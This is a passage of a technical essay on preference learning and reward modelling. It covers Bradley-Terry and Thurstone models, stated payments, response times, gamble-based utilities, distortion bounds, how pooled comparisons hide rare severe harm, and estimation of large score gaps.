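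Using strengths instead of scores undoes the logarithm but still doesn't recover the ratio between the underlying amounts. A strength three times as large could reflect an amount 1.2 times, 3 times or 9 times as large, depending on how finely the judges discriminate. An analyst needs at least a few known amounts to determine which ratio is right.

With sounds or weights, an experimenter can compare the fitted scale with a physical measurement. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone extended the method to the seriousness of crimes, which has no such measurement. He granted that this required compromises "that the psychophysicist would not tolerate" and defined the seriousness of an offence as how serious people judge it to be. That definition is reasonable for a study of attitudes, but the resulting scale can't show whether one crime does ten times as much damage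 as another.

### When disagreement does track value

One reply to these doubts comes from random utility theory, the tradition behind the first premise. People choose less consistently between options of similar value, so disagreement carries information about value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this pattern as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It holds when people judge which of two lights is brighter and when they choose between colours or bets. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* also cites strong evidence that choices become more consistent as preferences get stronger, whatever formula the analyst uses for the relation.

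Some of this evidence is partly circular, because researchers use a logistic model to estimate utilities from choices and then find that choices are more consistent when the estimated utilities are further apart. Mosteller and Nogee avoided this problem in 1951. They offered people bets and calculated each person's utility for different sums of money using only the bets that person accepted about half the time. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with higher utility more often as the difference in utility grew.

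The reply is therefore sound for options that differ in the same way and are close enough that judges sometimes misjudge which is greater. If ten leaks of the same chemical differed only in volume, a larger gap in scores would be good evidence of a larger difference in volume or in its logarithm. But the regularity establishes only that judges become more consistent as the difference in value grows within one kind of choice. It does not establish how fast their consistency rises, or that it rises at the same rate for spelling and for medicine.

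### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum begin with a theorem about two AI systems that differ on two prompts, each giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must select the same system for both, which is the wrong choice for one developer. This happens because the comparisons don't record the relative size of the two improvements. The free constant for each prompt does not affect this result, since both systems answer every prompt.

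The theorem covers only noiseless comparisons, so it leaves open whether choice frequencies could reveal the size of the differences in value. To test this, the researchers hired five labelers and collected more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot responses. Labelers picked the better response and stated either the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one or, for some pairs, how much the improvement was worth relative to a reference improvement. This took roughly 6–10% longer than picking alone. One high value, 6.34, was for getting a proper answer about data structures instead of a response containing only a spreadsheet error code. Getting a more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

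They then trained language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and instead scores an answer by how much its log-probability changes during training. One version was trained only on the choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other was trained to match its score gaps to the stated payments. On pairs held out from training, the second version's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower than the first's.

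The payments therefore contain information that the Bradley-Terry gaps miss. However, the comparison favours the second version, because it was trained to predict the same quantity used in the test. Whitfill and Slocum do not report the correlation between the Bradley-Terry gaps and the payments, so the result does not show how badly the gaps rank improvements by importance. They also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would. This is weaker evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise within each pair but does not restrict how values vary from pair to pair.

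In a small test of the effect on trained models, labelers could compare two whole systems directly because they differed on only three prompts. The payment method favoured the labeler's preferred system in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. A larger experiment trained a chatbot on the full data:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
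|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as the labeler ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the pairs into substance and style. As the argument predicts, training on payments barely changed how often the chatbot ranked pairs correctly, but the chatbot did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on matters of style. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depended heavily on how strongly training held the chatbot to its starting point. The payment-weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6% with a looser hold, and 22.8% and 28.2% with a tighter one.

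Stated payments also have weaknesses. No money changed hands, and on a separate set of pairs the labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time. Prices can also contradict choices. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes a classic experiment with two bets, a 28-in-36 chance of $10 and a 3-in-36 chance of $100. Most people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, so even the order depends on the method.

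### Ratings, stated strength and response times

Asking for a rating out of five is simpler than asking for a price, but Whitfill and Slocum object that a 5 does not mean five times as good as a 1. Ratings also have a floor, so if a rude answer gets the lowest rating, an answer that gets someone killed can't be rated any lower.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Training on labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" then concentrates the model's probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The expected calibration error for these three levels, measured against labels that people and GPT-4o had verified, was 26.7% for the underlying language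 model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after adding the quality labels.

The labels come from outside the comparisons, so using them is a step towards value calibration. But the rating scale is coarse, and an AI system produced most of the general-purpose labels, with simple manual correction. Adding them improved results on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. The final score averages the nine ratings, which treats the gap between 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 8 and 9.

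Annotators can also state how strong their preferences are. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of responses, annotators labeled every preference as slight or clear. *ResponseRank* used these labels to train larger score gaps for clear preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. According to the paper, this is likely because annotators used the two levels unequally, which leaves little to learn from, and because people are unreliable at reporting how strong their own preferences are.

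Response times can be recorded without asking an extra question. People usually decide faster when the options are further apart in value, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this can resolve the problem of lopsided noise. In the earlier example, the judge chose the rival 40% of the time because it then seemed better by 4 units, so those choices should have been quick. If the minority choices are not too much faster than the majority ones, the majority choice reveals the true preference without further assumptions about the noise. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared. For example, someone who slowly chooses option C over A, and quickly chooses C over B, probably prefers A to B.

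*ResponseRank* applies this idea to reward models. It sorts each annotator's comparisons separately from fastest to slowest, because some people are faster overall, and trains the model to give faster choices larger gaps. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref worked poorly, possibly because they included time annotators spent recording reasons and other details.

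The best signal in that study was the level of agreement among the four annotators, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. But agreement is itself a choice frequency. All four annotators may quickly prefer the corrected typo in one comparison and the corrected dose in another. Agreement and speed can help a model learn which answer people prefer, but they measure how easy the decision was rather than how much depended on it.

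### Choices between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices can reveal magnitudes if the options include gambles. For three outcomes (no loss, a minor loss and a catastrophe), the procedure is as follows:

1. The analyst sets the value of no loss to 0 and that of the minor loss to −1. Both numbers are conventions.
2. The judge chooses between the minor loss for certain and a gamble that brings the catastrophe with probability $p$ and otherwise no loss. If $p$ is 1 in 10, the judge accepts the minor loss. If $p$ is 1 in a million, the judge takes the gamble.
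3. The analyst adjusts $p$ until the judge is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 1 in 1,000.
4. Indifference means that the two options have equal expected value, so if $u$ is the value of the catastrophe,

$$-1 = \frac{1}{1000} \times u + \frac{999}{1000} \times 0$$

and $u$ is −1,000. Measured from no loss, the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the minor loss. The plain ranking of the three outcomes would have been the same if the judge had been indifferent at 1 in 10 or at 1 in a million. The same question could separate the typo from the fatal dose: how small must the chance of printing the wrong dose be before a judge would accept it to avoid a certain typo?

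Bradley-Terry score gaps come from inconsistency in a judge's choices, but comparing gambles with sure losses works best when the judge is perfectly consistent. This method relies on four axioms, which Whitfill and Slocum list in their appendix. The first two are that the judge can compare any two options and that the judge's preferences are transitive. The third, continuity, means that at some probability the judge finds the gamble and the sure loss equally good. A judge who wouldn't accept any chance of a death, however small, to avoid a typo violates continuity, and no finite ratio describes how much worse that judge considers a death than a typo. The fourth, independence, means that mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the judge's preference between them.

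Real judges do not always answer consistently. *Experience and rationality under risk* measured utilities through choices of this kind. When participants faced one of their nearly balanced choices a second time, they answered the same way 70.8% of the time. The reversals showed no systematic direction, so averaging many answers would reduce this error.

Small probabilities cause a more serious problem, because the errors depend on how the analyst asks the question. Shubatt and Yang found that people seem to overweight small probabilities when asked what sure amount is worth as much as a gamble, and to underweight them when asked what probability would make a gamble worth as much as a sure amount. They attribute this to people drifting towards the middle of the range of possible answers when they find a comparison difficult.

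The experiments involved gains, but the same drift in losses would distort estimates of a catastrophe's cost, in a direction that depends on the question asked. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 million and the judge cares only about expected cost. If we ask what probability of catastrophe is as bad as losing $1,000 for certain, the judge should answer 1 in 1,000. If the answer drifts to 1 in 300, the catastrophe appears to cost only $300,000. If we instead ask what certain loss is as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the judge should answer $1,000. If that answer drifts to $3,000, the catastrophe appears to cost $3 million.

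An analyst can avoid tiny probabilities by working in stages. Suppose a minor loss is as bad as a 1-in-100 chance of a serious injury, and the injury is as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of a death. If independence holds, the analyst can multiply the ratios to find that the death is 1,000 times as bad as the minor loss. Errors multiply too, so if each ratio is double its correct value, the result is four times its correct value.

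### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices of language models, which raises the question of whether a large gap in utility between two outcomes means that a model will work harder for the better one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model to each one's choices. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

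They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, with a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing the promises. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect. Work done under a direct instruction to make a strong effort beat work done under the ordinary prompt in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the panel could detect it. The promises did have some effect when the sponsor would fund something generally harmful, as that work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

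## How pooling many judges hides rare severe harm

Suppose 100 people compare options A and B. Ninety of them are 1 unit better off with A, and ten are 100 units worse off. If everyone picks the option that is better for them, A wins 90% of the comparisons. The odds are 9 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model puts A's score $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, above B's. But the average effect of choosing A is a loss:

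$$\frac{90 \times 1 - 10 \times 100}{100} = -9.1$$

If the ten people stood to lose 10,000 units each, the average would be −999.1. They would still pick B, and the other ninety would still pick A. The fitted scores would stay the same, because the gap between them reflects how many people prefer each option rather than how strongly they prefer it. More careful judges would not help, because nobody has made a mistake.

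*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. The reward model can't account for this because it never receives the customer's income. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for any information that influences a judgement but is missing from the model's input.

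### What the pooled scores measure

With hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their Borda count, which is also the basis of a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against all the options, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$.

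The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each option. If the model predicted fewer wins for an option than it actually had, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, predicted and actual wins match for every option:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = m \times BC(a)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for an option with score $r_a$. It rises with $r_a$ and is the same function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

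The paper gives an example with three options in which this ranking differs from the ranking by average value. The last column shows the scores from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to this example.

| Option | Value to each person | Average value | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Y | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
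| Z | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

X has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Y still gets the highest score because 90% of people prefer it to Z.

Another way to calculate the Borda count is to replace each person's utility for an option with its percentile among that person's own utilities, and then average over people. Someone's least favourite option gets the same low percentile whether it would annoy them or kill them.

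Percentiles can protect a minority. Suppose we add nine mediocre options to A and B. The ninety people rank A first and B second, while the ten rank B first and A last. A's Borda count is 0.864 and B's is 0.873, so B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours consensus candidates, and suggests this may be one reason trained chatbots can feel like "the safe average". But the protection depends on the list of options rather than on the size of the harm. With seven added options instead of nine, A still wins, even if the ten people would lose 10,000 units each. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, since the ten could rank A last to help B win even if they liked some of the other options less.

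Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, such as a normal curve of fixed width. Rare severe harm violates this condition. If B is worth 0 to everyone, nobody deviates from B's average, but ninety people are 10.1 units above A's average and ten are 90.9 below it.

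Analysing the comparisons differently would not solve the problem in general. Suppose half of a population gains 3 units from an option and the other half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gains 1 and the other half loses 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split evenly on whether to take the option, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both.

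Ignoring extreme utilities isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a decision depended on average utility, one person with an enormous stake, real or claimed, could outweigh everyone else.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted choice could achieve by the average utility the method achieves, and take the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 3 could achieve as little as a third of the possible average utility.

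The analysis assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another are $\beta$ times the difference in their utilities. A higher $\beta$ means less noisy choices. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each person may provide only one. Because developers usually keep a trained language model close to the reference model it started from, the paper also considers a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two.

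The bounds depend on a quantity that is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large:

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

It equals 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the reference model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Bradley-Terry scores, or DPO | At least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$; at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
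| Nash learning from human feedback | $D$ | $D$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |

Instead of fitting scores, Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, that mixture would contain each move a third of the time. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later lowered the upper bound for the Borda count to $2D$, an improvement whenever $D$ is greater than 2. At $\beta = 10$, the bound falls from 25 to 10.

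These bounds are much better than those for voters who never make mistakes. Without noise, someone who barely prefers an option casts the same vote as someone whose life depends on it, and the Borda count's distortion is unbounded. With noise, people who barely care vote almost at random, so their votes partly cancel out. Suppose ninety people each gain 0.1 from A and ten each lose 1, for an average loss of 0.01. Without noise, A wins 90% of the comparisons. With logistic noise at $\beta = 5$, the ninety choose A 62% of the time and the ten almost never do, so A's overall win rate falls to 56%.

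A is still ahead, although B is better on average. If the chance of choosing A rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, from 0% for a loss of 1 to 100% for a gain of 1, the ninety would choose A 55% of the time and the ten would never choose it. A would win 49.5% of comparisons, so B would correctly come out ahead. With a straight line, the overall win rate depends only on the average difference in utility. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so strong preferences have too little influence. At $\beta = 5$, its slope is 1.25 at zero but averages only 0.49 over differences from 0 to 1, and the ratio of these slopes, 2.5, is $D$.

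No method can guarantee a distortion below $D$ from one comparison per person. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population with one special option. At $\beta = 5$, for instance, 4.8% of people might value the special option at 1 and each other option at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and each other option at 0.02. Every pair of options then splits people evenly, so the comparisons don't reveal which option is special. The special option has an average utility of 0.048, compared with 0.019 for each of the others. When there are many options, any method will therefore almost always pick one of the others.

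An analyst could avoid this problem with many repeated judgements from one person, but not with one anonymous comparison from each of a million people, because the analyst can't tell which comparisons come from people with similar tastes.

The exponential result for Bradley-Terry training comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the language model can give. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and there are three answers. One person in 2,000 values the second answer at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the first at 0.1, the second at 0 and the third at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve the third answer, which wins almost every time, but the reference model hardly ever produces it. The second answer beats the third in 0.055% of their comparisons, while the first beats the third in only 0.037%, so the second gets a higher score than the first. Training then favours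 the second answer, although everyone but that small minority prefers the first, which has 200 times the average utility.

Developers can reduce this mismatch. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse Bradley-Terry training with a cap on the scores in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They find that in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta$ times a measure of the mismatch. If the compared answers come from the reference model, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate. The exponential result is therefore a reason to choose the compared answers carefully rather than abandon Bradley-Terry scores.

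However, low distortion does not rule out rare severe harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of 100 in the opening example becomes 0, no change becomes 0.990 and a gain of 1 becomes 1. Option A then has an average utility of 0.9 and option B 0.990, so choosing A gives a ratio of only 1.10. Increasing the loss to 10,000 raises A's average loss from 9.1 to 999.1 units, but the ratio rises only to 1.11 because the scale always assigns 0 to the worst outcome.

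The guarantee also weakens as the worst loss grows. If a one-unit advantage wins 73% of a person's choices, $\beta$ is 101 for the smaller loss and 10,001 for the larger one, so the best possible guarantees are distortions of about 50 and 5,000, respectively.

### When the harmed group can be identified

If the ten people in the opening example belonged to a known group, a chatbot could give them B and everyone else A, and the average effect would be a gain of 0.9 units. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to known groups. Its method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns a rule that varies the mixture of answers a person gets according to which groups they belong to. With enough comparisons, the bound $D$ holds within every group on the list, relative to the best single mixture for that group.

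In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the method was trained on one simulated comparison per person, and utility was measured with held-out ratings. Its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which groups each user belongs to. The total number of comparisons required is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so a group that makes up one in 10,000 people needs about a thousand times as many as a group that makes up one in ten. The method also relies on being able to give people different options. A chatbot can mention the Pell Grant only to students who need it, but a town can't close a chemical plant for only some of its residents.

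### Reward models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean and a spread. Win rates then follow Thurstone's law with independent errors, except that the spread represents disagreement between people as well as noise. Another version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

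They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons are labeled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt wouldn't show which criterion had been used. They then checked how often each model ranked an unsafe answer above a safe one on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

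| Reward model | Unsafe answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution alone made the results worse. The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of their distributions, which penalises answers that satisfy one criterion and violate the other. The measured spread also showed the conflict between the two criteria. In the version with a mean and a spread, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both.

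A low quantile of these scores still does not measure the severity of harm. In the opening example, suppose the model gives B a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and gives A a 90% chance of 6 and a 10% chance of 4. These distributions predict exactly the observed win rate. They would predict the same rate if A's lower score were 1 instead of 4, so comparisons between A and B can't determine A's 1% quantile. Comparisons with other options can show how many of them rank above A for the people it harms, but this is still information about order.

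Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble, a set of reward models that each have a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. In the opening example, models with 90% of the weight would prefer A and models with 10% would prefer B. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be approximately calibrated for any population. In their experiments, ensembles matched the observed splits of opinion more closely than the best possible single reward model that always picks the same answer from a given pair.

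An ensemble preserves the minority's view, but the benefit depends on how developers use the ensemble. If users choose the model that suits them, the ten people can choose B, and the average effect is a gain of 0.9 units. If the system instead picks a model at random for each user, in proportion to the weights, an average of nine of the ten people whom A harms will still get A. The average loss then falls only from 9.1 to 8.2 units.

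The ensemble also can't show whether harm falls repeatedly on the same people. Suppose two policies each hurt 10 people in a group of 100. The same 10 people may be hurt both times, or 20 people may be hurt once each. Each policy gets a 90–10 split either way, so an ensemble can match the splits without establishing which case is true. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same proportions, so we can't recover the true mixture without knowing who made each comparison.

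They also show that developers can remove models with extreme views, which might endorse behaviour most people would strongly reject, while keeping the ensemble close to calibrated. But they measure how extreme a model is by how often its preferences differ from the population's, and the preferences of a model that represents people who suffer a rare harm may differ often for good reason. If the comparison between A and B were the only one, the preference of the model that favours B would differ from that of 90% of people. Removing that model would raise the ensemble's support for A from 90% to 100%. The calibration error, measured as a squared difference, would be only 0.01, whether each of the ten people lost 100 units or 10,000.

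## Why the largest gaps are the least well measured

Comparisons measure small gaps much better than large ones, even when every judge has the same values and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose the chemical plant has three hazards: a worn valve with a score of 0, a corroded pipe with 5 and a cracked reactor with 10. The pipe beats the valve in 99.3% of comparisons (odds of 148 to 1), and the reactor beats the valve in 99.995% (about 22,000 to 1). If engineers compare the valve with each of the other two 1,000 times, they should expect about 6.7 upsets (wins for the lower-scoring item) against the pipe and 0.05 against the reactor.

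The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, which is called saturation. Raising a gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.7. A model that gave the reactor a score of 5 instead of 10 would therefore pass most checks of preference calibration, even though it would understate the reactor's odds against the valve by a factor of 148.

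### The standard error of a gap

Suppose two items meet $n$ times and the higher one wins each comparison with probability $p$. The observed win rate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a small change in $p$ changes it by $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the gap:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

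| True gap | Expected upsets in 1,000 comparisons | Standard error from 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.06 | 400 |
| 1 | 269 | 0.07 | 510 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 | 950 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.15 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.39 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | No usable estimate | 2.2 million |

The same formula for the standard error can be written as $\sqrt{1/\text{wins} + 1/\text{upsets}}$. When wins far outnumber upsets, the first term hardly matters, and the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of upsets. Almost all the information about the size of a large gap therefore comes from the few upsets.

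*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) extends this result to large sets of items. For the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of an item's score is approximately one divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all its comparisons, where $p$ is the item's chance of winning. Comparisons with much weaker or stronger items therefore do little to reduce the variance. The paper's proof that the errors follow a bell curve also requires more data as the true scores spread out, because its condition contains the factor $e^{6M}$, where $M$ is the largest gap between any two true scores. This factor is about 160,000 for $M = 2$ and ten trillion for $M = 5$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these figures may exaggerate how much data an analyst needs in practice.

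If there are no upsets at all, the standard error formula fails, but the engineers can still calculate a lower bound on the gap. They look for the upset rate $q$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Toxicologists face the same problem when none of their test animals falls ill. Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010) use this formula in *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* to show that finding no illness in 100 animals is compatible with a risk of up to 2.95%. For 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 0.3%, which corresponds to a gap of 5.8.

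There is no matching upper bound. A gap of 10 would produce no upsets 96% of the time, and a gap of 100 would produce none virtually every time. Ten times as many comparisons without an upset would raise the lower bound by only 2.3. To show that the gap is at least 10, the engineers would need about 66,000 comparisons without an upset. If the gap were exactly 10, they should expect three upsets in 66,000 comparisons.

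### When one side always wins

As with the earlier example of ten straight wins, a record without upsets has no finite best-fitting gap. The slope of the training penalty determines what a fitting program does instead. For a correctly predicted comparison with gap $g$, the penalty is $\ln(1 + e^{-g})$, and its slope is

$$-\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

The slope is negative at every gap, but only −0.0067 at a gap of 5 and −0.000045 at a gap of 10. An algorithm that starts with a gap of 0 and repeatedly widens it by the size of the slope reaches a gap of 4.6 after 100 steps, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million, so the final gap depends on when the algorithm stops.

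The same thing happens with many items. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, write the slope of the log-likelihood for item $r$ as

$$w_r - \sum_j m_{rj}\,p_{rj}$$

where $w_r$ is the item's recorded number of wins, $m_{rj}$ is the number of times it met item $j$, and $p_{rj}$ is the predicted chance that it wins. If the item won every comparison, its recorded wins exceed its predicted wins at any finite score, so a higher score always fits better. Changing the link function to Thurstone's normal curve doesn't help. As Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, an unbeaten player gets an infinite score under both models.

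Statisticians call this problem separation. It also affects ordinary logistic regression, and Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses results from that field to work out which win probabilities a dataset forces to 0 or 1. A reward model can have the same problem on a larger scale. If a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the penalty on every pair, so the comparisons alone do not determine how large the scores should be.

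### Penalties that set the magnitude

The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme scores. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) explains why a penalty is necessary. Fitting without one amounts to assuming in advance that all scores are equally plausible, which puts nearly all the weight on enormous scores because there are infinitely many large numbers. The paper's solution is equivalent to giving each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons, the gap between their scores is then 2.8. With a quarter of an imaginary win and a quarter of an imaginary loss instead, it is 3.9.

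Another common choice is the ridge penalty, which subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly it pulls scores towards zero. For two items in a Bradley-Terry model, it gives these gaps:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Gap if A wins all 10 comparisons | Gap if A wins all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
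| 0.01 | 5.8 | 9.9 |

A reader who sees a gap of 5.8 can't tell whether it came from a thousand wins and a strong penalty or from ten wins and a weak penalty.

Analysts can choose the penalty's weight by testing which value best predicts held-out comparisons. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, offer a faster method. They count how often an item gets the same result in two different contests. If scores are widely spread, an item that wins once will usually win again, so frequent agreement implies that the penalty should be weak. In simulated tournaments, their method predicted results better than fitting without a penalty, especially when data were scarce. It also performed well when the true strengths included more extreme values than the bell curve it assumes would produce.

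This is good evidence that a tuned ridge penalty improves predictions of who will win. It's much weaker evidence about the size of an extreme gap, because that size barely affects the test result. Predicting a gap of 5 when the true gap is 10 raises the average log loss by only 0.006, compared with 0.69 for predicting even odds. The ridge penalty's weight is also tuned on the whole collection of items, so the score of a hazard that never loses depends partly on how widely the other hazards are spread.

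Hamilton and Tawn use real data to show how much the choice of penalty can matter. They reanalysed examiners' comparisons of 150 English essays by school pupils. In one study, software chose the pairs, increasingly matching essays of similar estimated quality. Each essay appeared in about 14 comparisons in that study, and in about 31 when they combined it with two other studies. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread.

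| Fitting method | Matched study | All studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | 1.52 |
| Firth's bias-reducing penalty | 4.02 | 1.40 |
| Default setting of a common marking program | 3.76 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 imaginary wins and losses against an average essay | 2.59 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 imaginary wins and losses, shared among all rivals | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| The same, with 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

In the matched study, the model without a penalty implies that an essay one standard deviation above average would lose to an essay one standard deviation below average about once in 10,000 comparisons. With the strongest penalty, it would lose about once in 18. The methods differed much less with more data.

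Matching similar essays made the problem worse. In a comparison of two strong essays, one has to win, and with so few comparisons, beating a highly rated essay can push the winner's score far too high. Hamilton and Tawn propose a correction that repeatedly simulates the assessment to estimate this bias. It worked well on artificial data, but they could not apply it to the essays because the details of the matching program were unavailable. They also call the literature on such assessments "frustratingly unclear" about which penalties researchers have used.

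The order is less sensitive than the gaps. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, studied datasets that have no finite best-fitting scores. He made the scores finite by adding a small perturbation, and in his numerical tests the ranking changed little with the size of the perturbation.

### Nine experts and nine types of vessel

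Fitting methods can disagree about magnitudes even when finite best-fitting scores exist. Van Dorp's slides on expert judgement in risk analysis, *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods*, present an exercise in which nine experts compared nine types of vessel. The resulting strengths were meant as inputs to a model of accident probability.

| Vessel type | Strength, maximum likelihood | Strength, least squares |
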